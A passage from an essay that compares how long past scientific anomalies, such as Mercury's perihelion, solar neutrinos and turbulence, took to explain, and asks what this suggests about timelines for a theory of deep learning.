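Lags counted from the date scientists recognised an anomaly are short partly because, as Lightman and Gingerich observe, scientists tend to ignore a problem they have no idea how to solve. The physicist Charles Misner said he did not think the flatness problem was serious until inflation offered an explanation. If scientists recognise an anomaly only when a solution is in sight, the lag from recognition to explanation will be short no matter how long they have known the fact.

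However, only the planets and the badly adapted animals are clear cases of retrorecognition. Newton was perplexed by the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, Humboldt and Wegener thought the fit of the continents needed explaining, and Dicke raised the flatness problem 12 years before Guth solved it. Lightman and Gingerich acknowledge that a few scientists may notice such an anomaly early. When they do, a historian can at least look for the first person who called the fact puzzling.

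### Disputed endings

The flatness problem may not have an end date, because some physicists deny that it was ever a problem. Helbig (2011), in *Is there a flatness problem in classical cosmology?*, points out that Ω approaches 1 in the early moments of any Big Bang universe that contains matter, whatever its value today. He compares cosmologists who find this remarkable to someone who sees a cannonball fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa and calculates that its speed was once extraordinarily close to zero, when this is only because somebody dropped it. He separately asks whether we should be surprised that Ω is still near 1 today, and concludes from calculations for different types of universe that we should not. If he is right, there was nothing to explain, and the 12-year lag doesn't measure how long an explanation took.

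Physicists agree that superconductivity needed explaining, but they disagree about when it was explained. Schmalian calls the Londons' theory of 1935 and Ginzburg and Landau's of 1950 correct descriptions, but reserves the word "explanation" for BCS theory of 1957. One could argue for an earlier date because, according to *Slippery Wave Functions V2.01* (2013), the equations physicists had before BCS already described the most important large-scale facts about superconductors.

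A later date is also defensible. In *From BCS to the LHC* (2008), the particle physicist Steven Weinberg notes that BCS theory is approximate, because it assumes that electrons interact only when their momenta are close to a particular value, while some properties of superconductors, including zero resistance, are exact. He argues that only an exact principle can fully explain exact properties. The principle he has in mind is *spontaneous symmetry breaking*, in which a system lacks a symmetry that the laws governing it have. In a magnet, for example, the atoms' spins line up in one direction although the laws favour none. Superconductors break a symmetry of electromagnetism called gauge invariance, and Weinberg says that their exact properties follow from this whatever the mechanism. The 1957 BCS paper does not mention symmetry breaking. Yoichiro Nambu took an important step towards the general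 principle in 1960, so by Weinberg's standard the lag would be at least a few years longer than 46 years. Weinberg still credits BCS with showing that superconductivity requires no new particles or forces.

*Experimental studies of superconducting gap structure and quantum fluctuations in novel superconductors* says that the ultimate theory of superconductivity has yet to be discovered, because BCS theory fails for cuprates and some other materials. Superconductivity would then still count as unexplained 115 years after its discovery. But this changes the question, because physicists in 1911 were not trying to explain cuprates.

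### Which cases people remember

Even with agreed dates, the sample would be biased toward anomalies that took a long time to explain. People remember superconductivity partly because Einstein, Bohr and Feynman failed to explain it. Historians rarely write about an odd reading that a physicist explained within days using known theory. The average lag of remembered cases is therefore longer than the average for all anomalies.

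Leaving out false alarms probably has the same effect. The astronomer Avi Loeb writes in Scientific American's *The Power of Anomalies* that most anomalies turn out to be misinterpretations or experimental errors, such as the claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, though he gives no count. If scientists usually find errors sooner than they develop new theories, a list without false alarms overstates how long an apparent anomaly takes to resolve. A forecaster cannot exclude false alarms from today's puzzles, because nobody yet knows which puzzles are false alarms.

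Leaving out unsolved cases and facts that nobody has yet found odd makes the average time to explanation too short. Scientists recognised some anomalies only after explaining them, and the average also shortens if historians date these from that recognition.

The sceptics' best argument is that nobody knows which of these biases is larger. Statistical methods can correct for unsolved cases on the list, but not for the other omissions.

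### An average that fits no case

Averages can also mislead when quick and slow cases are mixed. Fission took four weeks from the clear signal to the explanation, pulsars took three months, the two quantum Hall effects took a year each, and superconductivity took 46 years. The mean is nearly ten years, but none of the five cases took close to ten years. The median is one year, which would have been 45 years too short as a forecast for superconductivity.

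A forecaster can do better by taking into account how long a puzzle has already been open. Suppose scientists explain 80 of 100 quick puzzles within two years, but only five of 100 slow ones. That leaves 20 quick puzzles and 95 slow ones, so a puzzle still open after two years has only a 17 percent chance of being quick, down from 50 percent at the start. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to Breiman's question about why large networks don't overfit. It has been open for 31 years, so the short lags of Hall effects and pulsars are not much of a guide to it.

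### The case for a rough base rate

Defenders of base rates can reply that people will make forecasts anyway. Amodei expects reliable interpretability within 5 to 10 years, and without past cases he has little but his own judgment to go on. Expert judgment has failed badly before. In 1987, prominent physicists predicted that superconductivity in the cuprates would soon be explained. They would have done better to assume that it would take as long to explain as superconductivity in mercury, but no better to assume that it would take as long as the Hall effects. This example therefore cannot show that rough reference classes generally beat intuition. Researchers would need to compare many recorded forecasts of both kinds to find out.

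Uncertain dates also matter less when the lags differ greatly between cases. The lag for superconductivity is 24 years if the Londons explained it and 46 if BCS did, a factor of about two, while the 46-year lag is more than 180 times as long as the one for pulsars. This reply fails for the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, where the lag could be anywhere from 4 to 323 years, so it works only for anomalies that scientists recognised when they found them.

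Another reply is that historians can fix the rules before they look at the lags. For example, they could adopt these:

- The lag starts with the first published demonstration of the effect in the kind of system under study.
- It ends with the first publication of the theory that reference works now give as the explanation, at a level chosen in advance, such as a microscopic theory.
- If there is no such theory, the case stays on the list as open.
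- The list includes only facts that someone had called puzzling in print before the explanation appeared.

On Lightman and Gingerich's account, the last rule excludes the planets and the badly adapted animals. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass stays because Newton had noticed the problem, and its lag is 323 years. Two historians using these rules can get the same number, but other reasonable rules would give different numbers. A forecaster would have to try several sets of rules and see whether the forecast changes much.

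### Dating double descent by rule

Under these rules, double descent counts as two cases. Vallet and colleagues demonstrated it in 1989 with linear classifiers, but they plotted the error against the number of training examples, not the number of weights. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) warns against confusing the two kinds of curve, though it says they are directly connected. In linear regression, the error peaks where the number of examples equals the number of weights, whichever one varies, so more data can make the model worse. With 100 weights and noise of variance σ², the error added by noise rises from about σ² at 50 examples to about 10σ² at 90, then falls back to about σ² at 200.

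In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings, such a model improves as soon as it moves away from the peak. If their result counts as the explanation, the lag for linear models is one year, from 1989 to 1990.

The neural network case starts in 2019, when Belkin and colleagues showed double descent in two-layer networks. Loog and colleagues agree that this went well beyond the earlier work. The case has no agreed end date. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*, which suggests that physicists were still proposing explanations then. Under the rules, neural networks are therefore an open case, now seven years old. A one-year lag counted from 2019 combines the start date for neural networks with an explanation for linear models.

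## Whether an anomaly fits existing theory or needs a new one

An average lag is misleading if it mixes quick cases with slow ones, so a forecaster could first sort anomalies by whether existing theory was enough to explain them. Laughlin could explain the fractional quantum Hall effect with existing quantum mechanics, but nobody could have explained superconductivity before quantum mechanics existed. If anomalies that need a new framework reliably take longer to explain, a forecast for deep learning should depend heavily on whether the field needs one.

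### Kuhn's puzzles and counterinstances

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian Thomas Kuhn, gives the best-known version of this distinction. Kuhn argued that most research takes place within a *paradigm*, roughly a framework and the methods and model solutions scientists learn with it. When an observation doesn't match the theory, scientists usually treat the mismatch as a *puzzle*. They assume the paradigm is right, and if they fail to solve the puzzle, people blame them rather than the theory. Sometimes a few scientists come to see the mismatch as a *counterinstance*, or evidence that the theory is wrong. The field may then enter a crisis that ends with a new paradigm.

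In the chapter *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn denies a sharp line between puzzles, which scientists expect to solve within the existing theory, and counterinstances, which count against it. Every theory always has some mismatches with observation, and scientists disagree about which ones matter. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald saw puzzles to solve within Newton's and Maxwell's theories, while Einstein saw the same problems as counterinstances.

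One of Kuhn's examples is the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth, which slowly moves around the Earth. Newton's calculation gave only half the observed rate, and for about sixty years Europe's best mathematicians could not correct it. Some, including Alexis Clairaut in 1747, proposed changing Newton's law of gravity. By 1750 Clairaut had shown that the error was in the mathematics and the law did not need to change.

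### Neptune and Vulcan

A century later, astronomers faced the same choice about Uranus. William Herschel discovered the planet in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times and taken it for a star, as *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) recounts. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published new tables of its motion. He could not find an orbit that fitted both the old and the new observations, so he blamed the old ones and left them out. Uranus soon drifted from his tables too, as it had from Jean Baptiste Delambre's earlier ones. *Game of Orbits* (2018) describes a third attempt that also failed.

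To explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suggested that a comet had hit it, that it had a massive moon, or that some thin medium was slowing it down. None of these fitted the data. The remaining explanations were an unseen planet or a law of gravity that changed far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law, according to Krajnović. He subtracted the pull of Jupiter and Saturn from the motion of Uranus and used the remainder to calculate the position of an unknown planet. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest in Berlin searched there and found Neptune that night, about one degree from the predicted position. The anomaly had taken 25 years to explain, counting from Bouvard's tables, or over 40, counting from around 1800, when Krajnović thinks the trouble was already clear.

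In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The *perihelion*, the point in its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) puts this advance, as seen from the Earth, at 5,599.7 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 of these, and the pull of the other planets accounts for nearly all of another 531.5. That leaves about 42.6. Le Verrier's figure for this remainder was 38, and Simon Newcomb corrected it to 42.95 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*.

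Le Verrier tried the solution that had worked before and proposed another unseen planet, called Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Observers reported seeing it many times. Eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 were still partly meant to look for it, according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), but no credible evidence turned up.

Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. If the force falls off as 1/r^(2+δ) rather than 1/r², the perihelion advances by a fraction δ/2 of a full circle on each orbit. Hall found that δ = 0.00000016 would be enough. A full circle is 1,296,000 arcseconds and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the advance is

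0.00000008 × 1,296,000 × 415 ≈ 43 arcseconds a century

But the same δ has to apply to every planet, and Berche and Medina note that it spoiled the results for the others.

In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the advance without any adjustable number. The extra advance on each orbit, as an angle in radians, is

Δφ = 6πGM/c²a(1 − e²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury, a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres. The formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century.

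The anomaly in Mercury's orbit took 56 years to explain, more than twice as long as the one in Uranus's. For much of that time, astronomers were not close to a solution. Kuhn points out that the discrepancy disappeared after a crisis "that it had had no role in creating". Einstein needed a new theory of gravity because Newton's conflicted with special relativity, which came out of problems with light and electromagnetism. The time it took to explain Mercury's orbit therefore depended mostly on when physicists studying light and electromagnetism ran into those problems.

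### A third of the expected neutrinos

Nuclear reactions in the Sun produce neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. In the 1960s Raymond Davis installed a tank holding about 600 tonnes of dry-cleaning fluid deep in a South Dakota gold mine. Occasionally, a neutrino would turn a chlorine atom in the fluid into an argon atom, which Davis could extract and count. John Bahcall used a model of the Sun to calculate how many argon atoms to expect. From 1968 on, Davis found only about a third as many, roughly one atom every two days.

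Many physicists suspected that the solar model or the experiment was wrong. A core only a few percent cooler than the model predicted would have explained most of the shortfall, because the number of high-energy neutrinos, the kind Davis mainly detected, depends on roughly the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre. In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested instead that the neutrinos were changing type on their way to the Earth, where Davis's fluid could detect only one type, the electron neutrino. But neutrinos can change type this way only if they have mass, and the standard theory of particles assumed that they had none.

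The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada tested this with 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, in which one reaction occurs only with electron neutrinos and another occurs equally with all three types. Its 2001 results, combined with measurements from Japan, already suggested that neutrinos were changing type. In 2002 SNO reported measurements of both reactions, which showed 1.76 million electron neutrinos arriving per square centimetre each second, compared with 5.09 million neutrinos of all types. The solar model had predicted 5.05 million, so Bahcall had been right about the Sun, and about two thirds of the neutrinos had changed type.

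The lag was about 34 years, although Gribov and Pontecorvo had the right idea after one year. Most of the lag was spent waiting for an experiment that could distinguish their idea from the possibility that the Sun was cooler than expected. The case also falls between Kuhn's two kinds, because physicists had to change what they believed about neutrinos but kept quantum mechanics and relativity.

### Pioneer's heat and the muon's magnetism

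Some physicists thought two later anomalies required new laws, but so far neither has. In 1998 John Anderson and colleagues reported that the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, launched in the early 1970s, were slowing down slightly more than gravity could explain. The extra acceleration towards the Sun was about 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, less than a ten-billionth of the acceleration of a falling stone. Theorists proposed changes to the law of gravity.

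But radiated heat carries momentum, so a spacecraft that radiates more heat away from the Sun than towards it gets a small push back. If the excess power is P and the spacecraft's mass is m, the acceleration is P/mc. For a Pioneer of about 241 kilograms, the observed value requires

P = 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 241 × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 63 watts

The plutonium generators on each Pioneer spacecraft produced over 2,000 watts of heat, so radiating slightly more of it in one direction would be enough to explain the anomalous acceleration. Anderson's team had considered heat and judged its effect too weak. In 2012, 14 years after the team reported the anomaly, Slava Turyshev and colleagues used recovered engineering data to model in detail how the spacecraft radiated heat, and found that no significant anomaly remained once they accounted for it.

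The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. The strength of that magnet, g, is slightly more than 2 because short-lived particles appear and disappear around the muon. In 2001 an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured a higher value of g than predicted, and Fermilab confirmed the result in 2021. Many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible.

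In 2025 Fermilab published its final result, and an international group of theorists revised the prediction. The values below are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| | Value of a | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Average of measurements, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The measured value of the muon's magnetic moment differs from the old prediction by almost six times their combined uncertainty, but from the new one by only 0.6 times. The measurement had barely changed since 2021, but the prediction shifted because theorists now estimate the effect of particles made of quarks with supercomputer calculations instead of data from collisions of electrons and positrons. Physicists still don't know why some of the collision experiments disagree with each other, so that disagreement is now part of the puzzle. The new prediction's uncertainty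 is also about four times the measurement's, so a smaller discrepancy could still appear later.

### Do new frameworks mean longer lags?

The contrast between Uranus and Mercury suggests that anomalies take longer to explain when they need a new framework. A slightly larger set of cases gives this rule mixed support.

| Anomaly | Reported | Explained | Lag in years | What resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
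| Moon's perigee | 1687 | 1750 | About 60 | Corrected mathematics |
| Speed of sound | 1687 | 1816 | 129 | The heating of compressed air |
| Uranus | 1821 | 1846 | 25 | An unseen planet |
| Pioneer | 1998 | 2012 | 14 | Uneven heat radiation |
| Muon g − 2 | 2001 | 2025, if the new prediction holds | 24 | A revised calculation |
| Solar neutrinos | 1968 | 2002 | 34 | Neutrino mass |
| Mercury | 1859 | 1915 | 56 | General relativity |

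Anomalies take longer to explain when they need a new theory. Superconductivity fits this rule, since physicists lacked the quantum mechanics needed to explain it for the first 15 years after its discovery. Fission, pulsars and the quantum Hall effects also fit, since physicists used existing laws to explain each within a year of a clear signal.

The speed of sound is a clear exception to the pattern that anomalies are explained sooner when they fit existing theory. Newton calculated that sound should travel at √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure of the air and ρ is its density. This gives about 280 metres per second at freezing point, but the measured speed is about 331. Newton had assumed that the air's temperature stays constant. In fact, a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, which makes the air stiffer and raises the speed by a factor of √1.4, or 1.18. Pierre-Simon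 Laplace published this correction in 1816. It required no change to Newton's mechanics, yet it took more than twice as long to find as the explanation of Mercury's orbit, which needed a new theory. According to Kuhn, it came unexpectedly from experiments on heat that people had done for a very different purpose. Superconductivity in the cuprates may be another exception, since it has been unexplained for 40 years and few physicists think it violates quantum mechanics.

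The rule also fails in the other direction, because new frameworks sometimes come quickly. In 1899 and 1900, experimenters found that the glow of hot objects departs from the accepted formula at long wavelengths. By December 1900, Max Planck had derived the right formula by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts. Avi Loeb, in Scientific American, cites this as an anomaly that classical physics could not have explained and that led to quantum mechanics. But nobody had a full theory of those fixed amounts until 1925, so the lag is about a year if Planck's derivation counts as the explanation, and about 25 years if only the full theory does.

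Chemistry has a similar case. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, although many metals gain weight when roasted. Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with his objections to the theory in 1772, less than a year after the first thorough study of this weight gain, and announced his oxygen theory of combustion from 1777 on. But in another chapter, *Crisis and the Emergence of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn says that some Islamic chemists already knew about the weight gain. In the seventeenth century several people correctly concluded that the metal takes something from the air, but most chemists at the time didn't think the problem mattered.

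A weaker rule fits these cases better. If an anomaly needs a new framework, scientists cannot explain it until someone develops that framework, which may depend on work unrelated to the anomaly. If the framework already exists, they may explain the anomaly quickly, but a missing experiment, a hard calculation or an ignored effect can still delay them for decades.

### Telling which kind it is

Even the weaker rule is useful only if a forecaster can tell early whether existing theory is enough. Le Verrier could not, even with excellent data on both Uranus and Mercury. He used the same method to predict Neptune from Uranus's orbit and Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, from Mercury's. Kuhn thinks there is probably "no fully general answer" to what makes an anomaly worth concentrated study.

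The size of a discrepancy is little help in deciding whether it needs a new theory. The muon discrepancy was tiny but seemed statistically decisive, and the prediction was at fault. The predicted motion of the Moon's perigee was wrong by a factor of two, but Newton's law was still correct. A better test is whether a small repair to the theory makes other predictions wrong, as Hall's did for the other planets. By the 1990s, solar physicists could apply a version of this test by using vibrations of the Sun's surface to measure the speed of sound inside it. The results matched the standard solar model closely enough to make a cooler core implausible, but they arrived more than 20 years after Davis's first results.

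Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age shows how convincing a wrong answer can look from inside the existing theory. Kelvin thought that the Sun shone by slowly contracting, which turns gravitational energy into heat. The available energy is roughly GM²/R, where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. Dividing by L, the power the Sun gives off, gives the time it could have been shining:

GM²/RL ≈ (3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules)/(3.8 × 10²⁶ watts) ≈ 10¹⁵ seconds

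Kelvin assumed that the Sun got its energy from gravitational contraction, which could have powered it for about 30 million years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. His mathematics was correct, and no energy source known at the time would have lasted much longer. The evidence against him came from geologists and biologists, whose explanations of how rocks formed and species evolved required hundreds of millions of years.

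In 1920 Francis Aston found that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 percent more than one helium nucleus. Arthur Eddington argued that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium and releases the difference in mass as energy, according to Einstein's E = mc². If a tenth of the Sun's mass takes part, this can keep it shining for about 10 billion years. Eddington's explanation came 58 years after Kelvin first published an estimate of the Sun's age, in 1862. Hans Bethe and others worked out the actual reactions only in the late 1930s.

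Astronomers still have to choose between fitting an anomaly into existing theory and changing the theory. Berche and Medina compare dark matter, unseen material that would explain the motions of galaxies, to an extra planet. They compare dark energy, which would explain the accelerating expansion of the universe, to a changed law of gravity. Nobody has directly detected dark matter, so it could in principle turn out to exist, as Neptune did, or not to exist, like Vulcan.

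### What deep learning might be missing

The disagreement about deep learning is similar. Simon and colleagues expect the methods of physics to carry over. Just as physicists study simple systems they can solve exactly, such as the hydrogen atom, theorists of deep learning study networks without nonlinear functions. They also simplify networks by imagining infinitely many neurons in each layer, as physicists imagine infinitely many molecules in a gas. Scaling laws correspond to early empirical laws such as those of Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and Planck.

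But methods can carry over even when the basic concepts are missing. Kepler's laws of planetary motion came before Newton's mechanics, which explained them, and Planck's law came before quantum mechanics, but explaining Boyle's law for gases did not take a comparable revolution. So we can't tell from simple regularities in neural networks whether explaining them will take a new theory. Simon and colleagues don't claim to have all the concepts, and one of their open problems is what a theory of natural data would look like.

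The most direct demand for new concepts comes from LawrenceC, who writes on the forum LessWrong. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (April 2026) describes how classical learning theory tried to explain why networks do well on new data. The theory set limits on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. In a typical result, the gap is at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d, the *VC dimension*, measures how many different patterns the model could fit. For a neural network, d is at least comparable to the number of weights. With 100,000 weights and 50,000 examples, the limit is about 1.4, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

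In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels and showed that the same design and training method can produce either memorisation or good predictions, depending on the data. Theorists hoped to find a better measure under which trained networks would count as simple, but this result means that no measure based only on the design and training method can explain why real labels lead to good predictions.

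LawrenceC considered this result nearly fatal to the classical approach. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that a standard 2014 textbook already covered methods that sidestep it, so theorists could conclude that they just hadn't found the right measure of complexity. Kuhn described this kind of disagreement, in which one person sees a counterinstance and another sees an unsolved puzzle.

LawrenceC argues in a comment that any theory claiming to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a clear new insight, comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, that sets it apart from older learning theory. Otherwise, people should doubt it until it produces interesting empirical results. LawrenceC gives the example of Kelvin, who could not have found the right age for the Sun through more theoretical work without knowing about radioactivity, relativity or quantum mechanics. By the 1930s,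 physicists knew what the Sun was made of and roughly how it produced energy. LawrenceC thinks deep learning researchers, by contrast, have found regularities such as scaling laws but have only a very rudimentary idea of how training produces capable systems.

Dmitry Vaintrob compares the theory of neural networks to physics before the Second World War. He argues that a set of tools may explain only a tiny fraction of what people observe until enough of the theory is in place, so early failures don't show that researchers are on the wrong track. Some failures do come from inadequate tools, as Kelvin's did, but the mathematics that at first failed to predict the motion of the Moon's perigee only needed more work.

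### Singular learning theory and infinite networks

Supporters of the statistician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* think they already have the kind of new insight LawrenceC wants. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of LessWrong posts, argues that classical learning theory rests on the wrong assumptions and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory instead.

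The insight concerns how many settings of the weights do nearly the same thing. Suppose that a model has one weight, w, and that its loss is w². The loss is below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of width 0.02. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as wide. Both models have one weight, but the second has far more room for good solutions. Classical statistics penalises a model with d weights, fitted to n examples, by

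(d/2) log n

Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the *learning coefficient* λ, which measures how fast the volume of good solutions shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. For a single weight w, λ is 1/2 if the loss is w² and 1/4 if it is w⁴. In a neural network, many combinations of weights produce the same function, so λ can be far below d/2, and a model with a huge number of weights can still count as simple.

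This applies to *Bayesian* learning, which considers every possible setting of the weights and favours those that fit the data better. Real training adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce error. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC's follow-up post, a researcher who works on singular learning theory says the theory does not explain why ordinary training generalises, but expects the gap between the two kinds of learning to be smaller than it looks. Another commenter objects that the theory's main results describe what happens as the number of examples grows very large, whereas the case in question has more weights than examples. The researcher replies that the results often work well for modest amounts of data. Under the original post, a commenter says the supposedly new insights are older and standard.

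LawrenceC's follow-up was more favourable to tools borrowed from physics. In one theory of networks with a very large number N of neurons per layer, each weight moves by only about 1/√N during training. That is too little to change what the neurons detect, so the theory leaves out much of what real networks learn. In the *mean-field* version, theorists scale the network's output differently, so the weights move by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows, and the neurons learn to detect new things.

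Greg Yang built a general theory that includes both versions and derived from it a rule for adjusting training settings as a network gets wider. The rule lets engineers tune a small, cheap model and use the same settings on a large one. LawrenceC considers this cumulative progress, with predictions that hold up in practice, but thinks a full theory is still far from established. Simon and colleagues note that the mathematics describes very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at practical sizes.

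Deep learning may not have a paradigm yet for its anomalies to overturn. Kuhn says that research during a crisis closely resembles research before a first paradigm, with many partial theories and little agreement. *Wait, you mean many people don't already see things this way?*, another forum post, describes learning theory in similar terms, with different groups knowing different pieces under different names and people still proposing rival explanations of generalisation in 2026. If that is accurate, electricity in the 1740s is a closer comparison than Mercury, where astronomers had an excellent theory of gravity and one small discrepancy. Several theories of electricity competed, none covered all the known effects, and according to Kuhn the experiments that produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, also forced the revision that gave electricity its first full paradigm.

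## Turbulence: known equations without a finished explanation

The argument from full observability also relies on knowing a neural network's update rule. Turbulence is the hardest historical test of this argument, because physicists have had the equations for flowing water since 1845 and still cannot derive the main properties of turbulence from them. It is therefore a censored case, now 143 years old counting from 1883, when Osborne Reynolds published the first careful study of how smooth flow becomes turbulent.

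### The equations of a fluid

Claude-Louis Navier derived the equations in 1822, and George Gabriel Stokes put them on a firmer basis in 1845. For a fluid of constant density ρ they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point and p is the pressure. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. Its first term is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and (u·∇)u is the change the parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the velocity is different. On the right, −(1/ρ)∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure, and ν∇²u is the friction between neighbouring layers, where ν is the viscosity. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation requires as much fluid to flow into any region as flows out.

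The difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change. In a flow of speed U and width L, this term has a size of about U²/L, while the friction term is about νU/L². Their ratio is the *Reynolds number*:

Re = UL/ν

Water has a viscosity of about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. In a pipe 2 centimetres wide, water moving at 10 centimetres per second therefore has a Reynolds number of 2,000. Friction smooths out disturbances at low Reynolds numbers, but disturbances can grow at high ones.

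### Dye in a glass tube

Reynolds worked in Manchester with glass tubes up to about an inch wide. He laid each tube in a tank of still water, drew water through it, and let a thin stream of dye into its flared mouth. At low speeds the dye formed a straight line along the tube. When he raised the speed enough, the line suddenly broke up some way down the tube and the colour filled the whole width. When he lit the tube with an electric spark, which made the motion look frozen, he saw that the colour consisted of curls.

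With very still water, Reynolds could keep the flow in a pipe smooth up to a Reynolds number of about 13,000. Later experimenters took more care and reached about 100,000. When others repeated the experiment with his apparatus in the twentieth century, the flow became turbulent at a lower number than he had found, because Manchester's traffic shook the apparatus. If the water was already disturbed when it entered the pipe, the disturbance died out only below about 2,000.

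The equations did not predict any of this. They have an exact solution for flow in a pipe, valid at every speed, in which the fluid moves in straight lines and fastest along the axis. Calculations suggest that a small enough disturbance to this flow eventually dies away. The discrepancy matters to engineers. At a Reynolds number of 10,000, the smooth solution gives a friction factor of 64/Re = 0.0064, while Heinrich Blasius's empirical formula for turbulent flow gives 0.316/Re^(1/4) = 0.0316. Pumping water through the pipe at the same rate therefore takes about five times the pressure that the smooth solution predicts.

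### Averaging creates new unknowns

Nobody needs to know the position of every eddy in a water pipe. In 1895 Reynolds proposed calculating only averages, by splitting the velocity into a mean U and a fluctuation u′. But the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. For example, a speed that alternates between 1 and 3 has the same mean, 2, as one that alternates between 0 and 4, but the mean of the squared speed is 5 for the first and 8 for the second.

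Because (u·∇)u contains a product of velocities, averaging the first equation leaves an extra term. Without an outside force, the result is

∂Uᵢ/∂t + Uⱼ∂ⱼUᵢ = −(1/ρ)∂ᵢP + ν∇²Uᵢ − ∂ⱼ⟨u′ᵢu′ⱼ⟩

where i and j stand for the three directions in space, a repeated j means a sum over all three, P is the mean pressure and the angle brackets mean an average. The last term contains the *Reynolds stress*, which is the momentum that the fluctuations carry from one place to another. Before averaging there were four equations and four unknowns (three components of velocity, and pressure). Now there are still four equations, but the Reynolds stress adds six unknowns.

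One can derive equations for those six from the original ones, but they contain averages of three fluctuations multiplied together. The equations for these contain averages of four, and so on. A much simpler equation, du/dt = −u², has the same problem:

d⟨u⟩/dt = −⟨u²⟩

d⟨u²⟩/dt = −2⟨u³⟩

d⟨u³⟩/dt = −3⟨u⁴⟩

Each line needs the next one. Physicists call this the *closure problem*, because the set of equations never closes.

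The only way to stop is to guess how some average depends on simpler ones. One natural guess, from the 1940s, was that averages of four fluctuations depend on averages of two as they would if the fluctuations followed a bell curve. When researchers could compute the consequences, in the early 1960s, they got negative kinetic energy for eddies of some sizes, which is impossible. Engineers today often use a model from the 1970s that treats turbulence as extra viscosity, equal to 0.09K²/ε, where K is the energy of the fluctuations and ε is the rate at which friction turns it into heat. The standard version has five constants, which its inventors fitted to experiments. It works well enough to design many pipes and ducts but does badly where a flow separates from a surface or swirls strongly.

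### Kolmogorov's law

Andrei Kolmogorov found a way to make a prediction without solving the equations. He started from Lewis Fry Richardson's idea that large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until they are so small that friction stops them. Energy enters at large sizes, passes down through the middle sizes and leaves as heat at the smallest. In 1941 Kolmogorov proposed that middle-sized eddies depend on only one property of the flow, the rate ε at which energy passes through them.

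This is enough to find how much energy eddies of each size have. Let k be the *wavenumber*, which is 2π divided by the size of an eddy, and let E(k) be the energy per unit mass at each wavenumber. The units are then m²/s³ for ε, 1/m for k and m³/s² for E(k). If E(k) depends only on ε and k, it must have the form Cε^a k^b, where C is a pure number. Matching the seconds gives 3a = 2, so a = 2/3. Matching the metres gives 2a − b = 3, so b = −5/3. The result is

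E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

Alexander Obukhov, Kolmogorov's student, published this form of the law the same year. Experiments put C at about 1.5. The best early test came in 1962, when Harold Grant and colleagues towed a probe through a tidal channel in British Columbia where the flow had a Reynolds number of about 10⁸. The energy followed the −5/3 power over more than a hundredfold range of eddy sizes. Measurements in wind tunnels, jets and the atmosphere give nearly the same result.

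Kolmogorov also derived an exact law. Take two points a distance r apart and let δu be the difference between their velocities along the line joining them. For middling r, the average of its cube is

⟨(δu)³⟩ = −(4/5)εr

This does follow from the Navier–Stokes equations, provided the turbulence is statistically the same everywhere and in every direction, and ε does not approach zero as the viscosity becomes very small. It is one of the few exact results about turbulence.

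The theory is wrong for other powers. By the same argument about units, the average of |δu|^p should grow as r^(p/3), but the measured exponents are different.

| Power p | Kolmogorov's exponent | Typical measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 2.2 |

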